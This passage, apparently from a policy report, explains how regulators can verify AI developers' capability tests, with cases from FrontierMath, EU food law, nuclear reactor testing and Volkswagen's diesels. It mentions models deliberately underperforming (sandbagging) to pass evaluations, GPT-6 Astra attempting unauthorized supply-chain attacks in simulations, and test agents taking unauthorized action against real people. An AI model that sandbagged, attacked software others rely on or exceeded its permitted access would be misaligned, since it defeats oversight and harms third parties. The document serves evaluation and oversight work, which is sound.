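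If the regulator sends hidden tasks through the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to see them. The regulator can ask the developer to commit to not keeping the tasks, or it can use each set only once.

### Leaving the developer to run the test

Sometimes the regulator can't get the model or the software around it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an exact repeat may be impossible if the method depends on company secrets or on infrastructure the developer can't share securely. In that case, the regulator can write a protocol that specifies the question, tasks, elicitation and number of runs, and have the developer's staff carry it out.

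This lets the regulator make the most important choices without any access to the model. But the developer's staff could try the tasks beforehand, dismiss an unwelcome run as a technical failure, or follow the elicitation instructions half-heartedly. The regulator can reduce these risks by releasing the tasks only when the test begins and requiring the logs of every run, including those that crashed. Elicitation is still hard to specify in writing, because good testers change their approach after seeing how a model fails.

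In a witnessed run, the regulator's staff watch the developer carry out its own test. They can confirm the model version, check that nobody discards a run, and note any settings missing from the written method. But they can't tell by watching whether a better prompt would have doubled the score. A developer could also rehearse in private and invite witnesses only once it knew the likely result. Witnessing is more useful when the developer follows the regulator's protocol, because the staff are then observing the part of the test that the developer still controls.

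### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose a developer reports a success rate of 12% and the regulator's independent test gives 31%. The two tests used different tasks and different elicitation, so either could have caused the 19-point gap. The regulator can separate them by also running the two mixed combinations, with the same model version and scoring throughout:

| | Developer's elicitation | Regulator's elicitation |
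|---|---|---|
| **Developer's tasks** | 12% | 28% |
| **Regulator's tasks** | 15% | 31% |

Changing the elicitation in the developer's test adds 16 points and changing the tasks adds 3, whichever the regulator changes first, so elicitation explains much more of the gap. The regulator should therefore ask the developer to improve its elicitation, and has little reason to object to its tasks.

As a formula, let *y*(*t*, *e*) be the success rate with tasks *t* and elicitation *e*, and let D and R stand for the developer's and regulator's versions. The average effect of elicitation is

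½[*y*(D, R) − *y*(D, D) + *y*(R, R) − *y*(R, D)]

The two orders agree in this example because better elicitation helps equally on both sets of tasks. If the regulator's own test had given 45% instead of 31%, better elicitation would have added 16 points in one order and 30 in the other, averaging 23. Changing the tasks would have added 17 or 3, averaging 10. These averages add up to the gap of 33 points, but they don't show that better elicitation helps much more on the regulator's tasks. The regulator should publish all four results so that readers can see this difference.

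Chance affects these estimates too. With 100 independent runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the effect of elicitation could be from 8 to 24 points, and the effect of tasks could be zero. Running each combination 400 times would halve the margin.

Each additional factor doubles the number of combinations, so three factors need eight sets of runs and five need 32. It makes sense for the regulator to begin with changes that need no new runs, such as applying a different scoring rule to existing transcripts or comparing the two sides' scores only on the tasks they both used.

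### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had access to the solutions for all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing.

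OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%. At least four things may have differed between the two tests:

| Factor | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 | Could outsiders isolate its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 | No, they had no access to the earlier version |
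| Problems | Possibly an older set of 180 | 290 | Partly |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own, unpublished | Epoch AI's, published | No |
| Computing budget | Unpublished | A fixed token limit | No |

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing power or the older problem set.

The scores limit how much of the gap the choice of problems could explain. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved, and 10% of 290 is 29. If the 290 included all of the older 180, the released o3 solved at most 29 of those 180 in Epoch AI's test, or 16%, so at least 9 of the 15 points would have another cause. Epoch AI could have calculated the exact figure from its existing records by counting o3's successes on the problems the two sets shared.

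OpenAI's own announcement contained a better clue. As Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out, it gave two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Glazer did not know what the higher score meant, but he thought it could reflect some combination of extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding and majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer.

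If both of OpenAI's scores came from the same model and the same problems, the difference between them must come from how OpenAI ran or scored the model. The lower score roughly matched Epoch AI's, so the apparent contradiction may have come mostly from comparing Epoch AI's result with OpenAI's higher score.

A similar gap appeared with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32% of the problems with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, and called the figure provisional. Epoch AI got 11%. Its published method also lets models run Python, so access to the tool alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

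Outsiders could not further separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the budget or the scoring. OpenAI could have done so by running the released o3 in OpenAI's own scaffold, first with OpenAI's usual budget and then with Epoch AI's limit. That limit may have mattered. Epoch AI raised it tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it, but has not said how often o3 exceeded it. ARC Prize's results for o3 don't settle the question either, because the model version and the computing power changed together.

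Both scores also came from a problem set that contained errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Swapping factors between OpenAI's test and Epoch AI's could not have exposed errors in problems they both used, because the method only explains why their results differ.

### Safety tests that others repeated

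Outside testers have also got different results from developers on safety tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a case involving RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. On the same subset of tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51. Anthropic scored its next model, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24, so the difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

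Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but thinks there may have been a good reason and that the company should have explained it. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell which difference in method caused the gap in scores.

The cause was clearer when outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation. On one set of tests, performance rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had argued from its low scores that the model had no dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman thinks this conclusion happened to be right, though Meta's tests did not support it. The repeated tests showed that Meta's elicitation was poor, but finding out whether the model could attack a real network would require different tasks.

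## Deciding whether an independent test is worth its cost

An independent test can replace the developer's question and tasks with new ones, but it takes money, specialists and time. It is worth ordering only if the loss it is expected to avoid by changing the decision, called its value of information, is greater than its cost. Comparing the two takes only a short calculation for a single approval decision.

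### One approval decision

Suppose a regulator can approve a new model or delay it. Approving a dangerous model would cost society $10 billion, and delaying a safe one would cost $200 million because people would go without it. Approving a safe model would cost nothing, and neither would delaying a dangerous one, since the developer can fix it in the meantime. These figures and the error rates below are invented.

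Let *p* be the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous after reading the developer's evidence. Approval has an expected loss of *p* × $10 billion, and delay has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $200 million. These losses are equal when *p* is 200/10,200, or about 2%. With no further evidence, the regulator should approve the model if *p* is below this break-even point and delay it if *p* is above it.

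Among 1,000 models that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, we would expect 10 to be dangerous and 990 to be safe. An independent test with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 would flag 8 of the dangerous models and 99 of the safe ones. A reanalysis with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag 2 of the dangerous models and about 20 of the safe ones.

| What the regulator does | Dangerous models approved | Safe models delayed | Average loss per model |
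|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every model | 10 | 0 | $100 million |
| Delays every model | 0 | 990 | $198 million |
| Delays those the reanalysis flags | 8 | 20 | $84 million |
| Delays those the independent test flags | 2 | 99 | $40 million |

The last figure, for example, is (2 × $10 billion + 99 × $200 million)/1,000. Without a check, the regulator would approve the model and expect to lose $100 million. The reanalysis is therefore worth about $16 million and the independent test about $60 million, before subtracting their costs.

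Now suppose the chance of danger is 5%, so that 50 of the 1,000 models are dangerous. Approval has an expected loss of $500 million and delay $190 million, so the regulator would delay. A reanalysis can help only if a good result would change that decision. Of the 971 models that pass the reanalysis, 40 are dangerous. That is 4.1%, still above the break-even point of 2%, so the regulator should delay whatever the reanalysis finds, and the reanalysis is worth nothing.

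The independent test passes 865 models, of which 10 (1.2%) are dangerous, a rate low enough for the regulator to approve them. The expected loss falls to $119 million, so the test is worth about $71 million. Most of the benefit comes from letting people use safe models that the regulator would otherwise have held back.

An outside test is much less useful if it misses the same abilities as the developer's test, which may happen if, for example, the testers adopt the developer's software and computing budget. Suppose this lowers the test's sensitivity to 0.3. At a 5% chance of danger, 35 of the 890 models it passes are dangerous, or 3.9%. The regulator should again delay regardless of the result, so the outside test is worth nothing.

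To try other figures, let *s* be the check's sensitivity, *c* its specificity, *H* the harm from approving a dangerous model and *D* the cost of delaying a safe one. If the regulator would otherwise approve, the check is worth

*psH* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*D*

which is the harm it prevents minus the cost of its false alarms. If the regulator would otherwise delay, the check is worth

(1 − *p*)*cD* − *p*(1 − *s*)*H*

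which is the benefit of releasing safe models minus the harm from the dangerous ones it passes. If either result is negative, the regulator does better to ignore the check, so its value is zero.

| Check | Value at a 1% chance of danger | Value at 5% | Chances of danger at which it has any value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | $16 million | Nothing | 0.2% to 2.4% |
| Independent test | $60 million | $71 million | 0.25% to 8.3% |
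| Independent test with the developer's blind spot | $10 million | Nothing | 0.7% to 2.5% |

The good independent test is worth the most, about $137 million, at the break-even point. At that point, the regulator has the least reason to prefer one option over the other, so new evidence is most likely to change its decision.

### Using both checks

A regulator will usually reanalyze the data first because that is cheaper. The independent test is then worth less than the table shows, because the reanalysis has already caught some of the dangerous models. If the two checks' errors are independent and the chance of danger is 1%, adding the test is worth about $45 million instead of $60 million.

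At 5%, a regulator that orders both checks and delays any model that either one flags reduces its expected loss by about $88 million, compared with $71 million for the test alone. The reanalysis catches some dangerous models that the test misses, so a regulator shouldn't skip it just because a good result can't justify an approval by itself.

These gains shrink if the checks tend to miss the same models. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms might look weak in both the developer's transcripts and the new test.

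### How much depends on guesses

A real regulator would have to guess most of these inputs. The harm from a dangerous model is probably the hardest to estimate, and greater harm makes the test more valuable only up to a point. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, the independent test is worth nothing when the harm is $1 billion, because the false alarms cost more than the harm it prevents. It is worth $138 million if the harm is $20 billion. At $100 billion it is worth nothing again, because a test that misses one dangerous model in five isn't good enough to justify approval. The regulator then needs a more sensitive test or should delay.

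The cost of delay is easier to estimate, but the developer has the best information about it and a reason to exaggerate. If the developer persuaded the regulator that delay would cost $1 billion, the break-even point would rise from 2% to 9%. The regulator would then approve a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous unless a check flagged it.

Testers can measure sensitivity and specificity by trying their methods on models whose abilities they already know. In the sandbagging contest, the detection team at first flagged one of the two underperforming models and all three harmless ones, a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of zero. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but a check with those error rates would be worthless, because a flag is evidence of danger only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

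The chance of danger is a judgement, and the developer's own evidence heavily influences it. A regulator can at least check whether its decision depends on the exact figure. In this example, the independent test is worth ordering if the chance of danger is anywhere between 0.25% and 8.3%, so officials who disagree about whether it is 1% or 5% can still agree to order the test.

### What AI evaluations cost

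Published figures for recent AI evaluations and related reviews mostly concern time:

| Work | Time | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's quick automated tests | One to two weeks, with the report | |
| METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 claims about automated research | About seven weeks | |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Eleven weeks | About two and a half full-time staff |
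| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site, over three visits | About $400,000 of AI credits |
| Search for sandbagging models in the contest | 160 person-hours, then another 80 | |

These give a sense of scale, although most were not independent tests of a dangerous ability. The eleven-week assessment used about 28 person-weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, it cost roughly $280,000, less than 0.5% of the $60 million the independent test is worth in the example. A test costing ten times as much would still be good value.

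Delay can cost far more than the test itself. Suppose the $200 million loss comes from a delay of 100 days, or $2 million a day. At a 1% chance of danger, 891 of every 1,000 models are safe and pass the test, but must wait for the result. Averaged over all 1,000 models, that wait costs about $1.8 million per model per day. (Safe models that fail are excluded because they wait 100 days either way.) The delay would cancel out the test's $60 million value after about 34 days. A two-week test would still be worth about $35 million, but an eleven-week test would cost more than it was worth if release had to wait for it.

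This is a good reason to start testing before the developer finishes its own work, or to begin with a short round. But a short test may be less sensitive, so a regulator that cuts a test from six weeks to one may shorten the delay and end up with a result too weak to change its decision.

Skilled testers are also scarce. A team that spends a month on a model that is probably safe can't spend that month on a more worrying one. Counting only the team's salaries misses this, so a regulator with one biosecurity team should compare the test with the best other use of the team's time.

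### When a test is likely to be worthwhile

Few regulators will have good enough figures to rely on the formula, but it helps explain which cases deserve a test.

A result close to a capability threshold is a strong candidate for independent testing, because even a modest error could put the model on the wrong side. A large error is harder to rule out when the developer discloses little about its elicitation, so the regulator should ask for those details before deciding to test. Providing them takes the developer very little effort, and a refusal is a reason to test.

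An independent test is also worth more when all the existing evidence comes from the developer. If two outside groups have already looked for the same ability with different methods, a third is less likely to find something new. But several teams that used the developer's tasks and tools might all have missed the same thing, so the regulator should consider how many different methods were used as well as how many teams did the testing.

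An independent test is useful for a decision only if the result could change it. A regulator gets no value from testing a model before release if it has no power to delay the model or has already promised to approve it. The same is true if the results arrive after approval and the regulator can't withdraw the approval. Before ordering a test, officials could write down what they would do if it found danger and what they would do if it didn't. If the answers are the same, the test is hard to justify as an aid to that decision.

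A cheap third option can also make a test less valuable. Suppose the developer could add safeguards that cost $30 million and prevent 90% of the harm. At a 1% chance of danger, approving the model with these safeguards has an expected loss of $40 million, about the same as testing it and delaying it only if it fails. If the safeguards are available, the test is worth only about $9 million. But the 90% figure is also a safety claim that may need checking.

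This model covers one decision about one product, so it leaves out the possibility that developers test more carefully when they know a regulator might test too.

### Verification studies in EU food law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out when the EU's food regulator, EFSA, should pay for new experiments, called "verification studies". It explains that companies have to prove that products such as pesticides are safe before selling them, because this protects health better than making authorities prove them unsafe. The regulation added verification studies because the public was concerned that EFSA relied mainly on industry studies.

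Article 32d of the European Union's general food law allows the European Commission to request an independent study "in exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results". EFSA commissions the study and must publish it. The study may cover more than the evidence in dispute, for instance if new science has become available. Because the EU funds these studies, the Commission should, under the 2019 regulation, use them proportionately and consider the views of the European Parliament and member states before triggering one. Applicants still have to demonstrate safety themselves.

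Limiting new studies to cases where existing results conflict makes some sense. When good studies disagree, the regulator is more likely to be close to its break-even point, and a new study could settle the matter. But conflict is a poor guide when only one party has produced evidence. If a company designs every study of its product and they all share a flaw, the results will agree. An AI regulator that adopted this rule might never test a model whose developer had elicited its capabilities badly, because nobody else would have produced a conflicting result.

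"Serious controversies" is a broader trigger, but a public controversy doesn't always involve a decision that new data could change. Some disputes are about how much risk is acceptable, which another experiment won't resolve.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power. The weedkiller glyphosate would be an obvious candidate, since the 2019 regulation cites a citizens' initiative to ban it as evidence of public concern about the transparency of industry studies. In June 2025 the Commission asked EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency to evaluate new data from the Ramazzini Institute in Italy on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the agencies met the institute's researchers that December. In this case the regulators were rechecking an independent experiment that someone else had already done, which is much cheaper than commissioning their own.

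The same law contains less expensive remedies, including one that makes it harder for companies to hide unfavourable results. Companies must notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application, including the planned start and completion dates. If they omit a notified study without a valid reason, the application is inadmissible. They can resubmit it with the missing study, but EFSA waits six months before starting to assess whether the new application is valid.

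The law also requires a company that wants to renew an approval to tell EFSA which studies it plans, and EFSA consults the public and advises on their design. For a first approval, the 2019 regulation leaves design to the applicant and limits EFSA's advance advice to the rules and the content required for the application. An AI regulator could similarly comment on a developer's test plan for a small fraction of the cost of running its own test. The developer would still run the test, though, so the elicitation might still be weak.

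### The NRC's experiments on the AP600

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a more active approach when the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse sought approval for the AP600 in the 1990s. Most reactors use pumps to push cooling water into the core in an accident, but the AP600 relies on gravity, which provides much weaker forces. Small changes in temperature or pressure could therefore matter more, and engineers had not sufficiently tested the available computer codes under these conditions, according to *NRC Confirmatory AP600 Safety System Phase I Testing* (Rhee, Kukita and Schultz, 1995).

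Westinghouse planned to test the whole cooling system only at low pressure, where it expected the greatest difficulties. It proposed to cover the earlier, high-pressure part of an accident with computer codes that it had checked against tests of separate components. NRC staff found several kinds of accident in which the gravity-fed systems would have to work while the pressure was still high. Reanalyzing the low-pressure data could not have shown whether those systems would work at high pressure.

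The staff responded in January 1992, when James Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, told the commissioners in *Integral System Testing Requirements for Westinghouse's AP600 Plant* (Taylor, 1992) that Westinghouse needed full-height, full-pressure tests of the whole system before final approval. He warned that this could delay the schedule. By July, Westinghouse planned to run high-pressure tests at SPES, a facility in Italy.

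The NRC staff also wanted to run their own experiments. Taylor (1992), in *Need for NRC-Sponsored Confirmatory Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Design*, wrote that the NRC needed data to validate the codes it used to audit the reactor and to confirm that the systems did not interfere with one another in unexpected ways. Sharing Westinghouse's low-pressure facility looked cheap, but the staff worried about conflicts of interest and having to wait for Westinghouse to finish.

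For high-pressure testing, the staff first estimated that modifying ROSA, a test facility in Japan, could cost up to $5 million over three years. A new American facility would cost $25–30 million and could represent the AP600 more faithfully, but it might not produce data until after the NRC had certified the design. The staff thought late data would be acceptable because they would only confirm safety margins already used in the decision. If so, the experiments would have had little value for that decision, although they might have helped with later ones.

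The NRC's two advisory committees disagreed about the plan. In *Integral System and Separate Effects Testing in Support of the Westinghouse AP600* (1992), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that SPES could meet all the high-pressure needs and that NRC staff could gain the experience they wanted by analyzing Westinghouse's tests. ROSA differed from the AP600 in ways that could make its results hard to interpret. The committee preferred to spend the money on testing individual phenomena and analyzing the results from Westinghouse's facilities, with the option of running the NRC's own tests at SPES later.

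The Nuclear Safety Research Review Committee supported the ROSA plan in a report sent by its chairman, Morrison (1992). The NRC wanted to test up to and slightly beyond the accident conditions the reactor had to withstand, in case something unexpected happened there. Westinghouse would also have priority at SPES, so its delays could hold up the NRC's tests.

The strongest argument for ROSA was its size. It represented the AP600 at about 1/30 of its volume, compared with 1/395 for SPES. Small facilities lose heat too quickly relative to the water they contain, which can distort the results. If the NRC had also used SPES, its data could have had the same distortion as Westinghouse's. ROSA had a different defect, since each of its two cooling loops had one pipe returning water to the reactor instead of the AP600's two. A second facility with different flaws can reveal errors that repeating tests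 in the first would miss.

The NRC chose the ROSA facility. Under the agreement the NRC (1992) announced that October, the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute would run the experiments, and the NRC would supply the new equipment and analyze the data. The NRC called the work "confirmatory", but it was an independent test because the NRC chose both the facility and the test conditions.

Taylor (1994), in *Confirmatory High Pressure Integral System Testing of the Westinghouse AP600 Safety Systems*, put the cost of the first phase at $10.5 million, about twice the staff's first estimate. This included $7 million for modifying the facility and $3 million for analysis. The cost had risen by $0.7 million since June 1992 because of a stronger yen, a Japanese tax, changes to Westinghouse's design and extra strengthening of a water tank. A second phase would add up to $3.5 million. The Japanese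 institute paid the facility's operating costs, so the full cost was higher.

Testing began in April 1994, about six months late. The NRC had expected to finish its design assessment that November, before the first phase of testing would be complete. But the final safety report was not issued until September 1998 (Travers, 1999, *Final Rule*), so the staff had the data in time.

The researchers ran 14 tests, including leaks of various sizes, a broken steam pipe and a complete loss of power. The core stayed cool in all of them. One staff concern was that steam might condense violently in the tanks that supply emergency water. It didn't, because circulating water had already warmed the top of each tank.

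The tests revealed three effects that needed further study: rapid condensation that could cause water hammer (a pressure surge that can damage pipes), a large temperature difference within one pipe, and oscillations in flow and pressure across the system late in the accident. The published summary, *NRC confirmatory AP600 safety system phase I testing*, reports no harmful interactions between systems, but the researchers still had to establish whether the three effects would occur in the real plant. Shotkin and Kukita (1997) later reviewed the results and identified processes that could delay the release of pressure or the flow of water from the main emergency tank.

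The NRC did not require these tests for certification, and they mainly showed that the cooling system worked. This result doesn't mean the money was wasted, because the staff could not have known it beforehand. In the invented example, where an undetected flaw would have cost $10 billion, $14 million of testing was justified if it had more than a 0.14% chance of finding a flaw and preventing that loss. This is the chance that the NRC's tests would catch a flaw that Westinghouse's missed. It fell once Westinghouse agreed to test at high pressure, and the two committees in effect disagreed about how much. The NRC also used the data again when it reviewed the AP1000, a larger reactor based on the same design.

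## Designing and running an independent test

An independent test can correct the developer's errors only if it differs from the developer's test where that test was weak. Most of the decisions that determine this come before the first run. Consider again the developer that claims its model can't break into a company's computer network without human help. A regulator could write a one-page protocol like this invented one:

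| Step | Entry in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can't take over a small company's network without human help |
| Refuting result | At least one complete takeover, confirmed by a person who has read the transcript |
| Tasks | Three simulated networks, written for this test and kept secret |
| Model versions | The final version without refusals, and the version the public will use |
| Elicitation | 100 million tokens per attempt, after two weeks of work on prompts and tools |
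| Sample and scoring | 100 attempts per network; a run that uses up its budget is a failure, and staff repeat a run that crashes |
| Records | Every transcript, including crashed runs, on servers the model can't reach |
| Limits to report | No human defenders, no further training of the model |

### The claim and the result that would refute it

A developer's safety argument contains many claims, and the regulator should test the one that would be most harmful if false. For example, if the developer were wrong that its model can't take over networks, it would be about to release a dangerous tool with only ordinary safeguards. If the model were slightly better at chemistry questions than reported, probably nothing would change.

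The regulator then writes down what result would refute the claim. UK AISI eventually wants to match each capability threshold with a set of tests and define in advance which results count as crossing it. Without such a definition, the developer can dismiss any success by saying the task was too easy, and the tester can present any partial success as alarming. In the example, one takeover is enough to refute the claim, because the developer said "can't" and an attacker can keep trying.

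UK AISI also drafts its report before it receives the model, including the methods, the scoring and the kinds of headline statements it expects to make. It leaves the final prompts and tools open because testers have to adapt them to the model. Drafting early discourages selective reporting, as registering drug trials does, and saves time when a release is close.

Testing claims about what people can do with the model's help requires human participants. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with existing tools such as internet search. The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. UK AISI finds such studies too slow to cover every subject. Official guidance is still at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and is taking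 comments until 22 February.

### Tasks and model versions

Public tasks go out of date quickly. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, asks models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best score in a government comparison published in July 2026 was 57%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training and built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The regulator's own tasks avoid this problem as long as they stay secret.

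The tasks should vary in difficulty, because if they are all equally hard, a model's score could jump from zero to full marks without warning. UK AISI gives partial credit by breaking long tasks into milestones. One such task, The Last Ones, has 32 steps on a simulated company network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Partial credit lets the regulator see a model advance from step 11 to step 17, even if it doesn't finish the task.

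Testers also need practice tasks. If they adjust their prompts on the same tasks that count towards the result, the score will overstate what the model can do on new ones. UK AISI therefore keeps the two sets apart.

The protocol also has to name the exact model versions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a second round of tests on a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model, including the earlier checkpoint, had completed Cooling Tower before. A regulator that had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have had outdated results on Cooling Tower within weeks.

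To test a claim about a model's abilities, UK AISI asks for a version trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and for permission to train that version further. To test a claim about safeguards, it needs the version the public will use. It has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model to gain time, but nobody yet knows how similar the proxy has to be to the final model.

### The elicitation budget

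A tester can estimate the token budget a task needs from how long the task takes a person. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared the two for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Tasks vary widely around this trend, but it is a better starting point than last year's budget.

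A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones a regulator cares about. No model completed The Last Ones, a longer cybersecurity task, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who allowed 10 million would have recorded no completions. On shorter cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

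Attackers can afford large token budgets. At DeepSeek's spring 2026 prices for its V4 Pro model, 100 million tokens cost at most $348, even if all of them were output. The 300 attempts in the invented protocol would therefore cost at most about $104,000. Leading American models are more expensive, but a serious criminal group could still afford many attempts.

The tester should run the model at several budgets to see whether the success rate is still rising at the largest. UK AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, which would help regulators who can't pay for both kinds of run.

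The developer's own prompts are worth trying too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt Z.ai wrote for it.

### Sample size and scoring

If the model succeeds in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one success in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For that chance to reach 95%, 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05/ln 0.99, or about 298.1, which means the tester needs 299 runs.

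| True rate per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is roughly 3 divided by the success rate. If 299 runs produce no success, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% under the conditions tested. In the invented protocol, no successes in 300 attempts would put the average rate across the three networks below 1%, but the limit for any one network, with 100 attempts, would be 3%. Three networks are also too few to represent every company's network. A regulator worried about variety should create more networks and run each of them fewer times.

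Misbehaviour can be far rarer than 1%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks in one of OpenAI's simulations, or about one per 1,600. At that rate, an outside tester would need about 4,800 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event, and would have a 17% chance with 299 runs.

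The alternative is to build situations in which the behaviour is more likely. UK AISI (2026) ran simulations targeting one kind of misbehaviour, unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which the model tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's broader simulation, however, had produced 34 serious flags for Astra against 73 for its predecessor. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better overall and worse in one respect. A regulator that had only reanalyzed OpenAI's simulation could easily have missed the increase in supply-chain attacks.

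The tester should also fix the number of runs, or a rule for stopping, before testing begins. A tester who stops as soon as the results look good will report a biased rate. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues runs where the estimate is uncertain and stops them where it is precise. This is a sensible use of money as long as nobody changes the rule midway.

The protocol should also set the scoring rules, including how to count timeouts, refusals and crashes, and who decides when a success is doubtful. UK AISI often uses AI models to grade written answers. It gives the models marking guides written by experts and calibrates the models' grades against experts' own scores.

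### Records, containment and limits

An independent tester controls its own records, so it can avoid most of the gaps that the investigators found at OpenAI. It can copy each transcript to separate storage during the run, along with the exact prompts, software versions and settings. Another team should be able to repeat the analysis without asking the tester what it did.

An independent test also has to control the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cybersecurity test in which agents had access to the open internet and ran with some safety filters disabled. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems. Agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organisations. A closed network would have been safer but less realistic, and a tester should choose an open network only if the claim can't be tested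 without one.

The published report should give the budget, the model version, the number of runs and anything the testers left out. Its conclusion should cover only what they tested, for example "The model didn't take over any of three undefended networks in 300 attempts at 100 million tokens."

### Volkswagen's diesels

One of the best-known independent tests in recent decades was small and cheap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how much European diesel cars sold in the United States polluted in ordinary driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University's Center for Alternative Fuels, Engines and Emissions (CAFEE), who tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. According to CAFEE (2019), the engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000.

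For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on five routes in California, including motorways, the centres of three cities and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator separately ran the two Volkswagens through the official cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds that a car follows on rollers in a laboratory.

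The legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, was about 0.043 grams per kilometre:

| Car | Official laboratory cycle | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15–35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5–20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had there.

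The engineers had good evidence against several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, and the engineers compared their portable equipment with laboratory instruments. The Jetta emitted more while its particle filter was cleaning itself, but the increase of roughly 19% to 90% was far too small to explain a fifteenfold excess. The BMW's results were also good evidence that a diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

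The choice of routes strongly affected the result. The Passat averaged six times the limit on its long trip but stayed below it on flat stretches with the cruise control set at 120 km/h, so it would have passed a test run only under those conditions.

Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not identify the cause. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software that recognized the official test and reduced emission controls at other times. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acknowledged that the university's work had raised the question, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported.

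Independence alone would not have exposed the software. The cars passed in the regulator's own California laboratory, on a cycle regulators had chosen, because Volkswagen knew exactly what the test would look like. The EPA's checks of cars in use, which covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, had not revealed the problem either. The Swedish government commissioned tests of 65 vehicles in 2014. The Swedish Transport Agency (2014) reports that the testers used the official European laboratory cycle and the one due to replace it. Cars with software designed to recognize the official cycle would have passed that part of the programme too.

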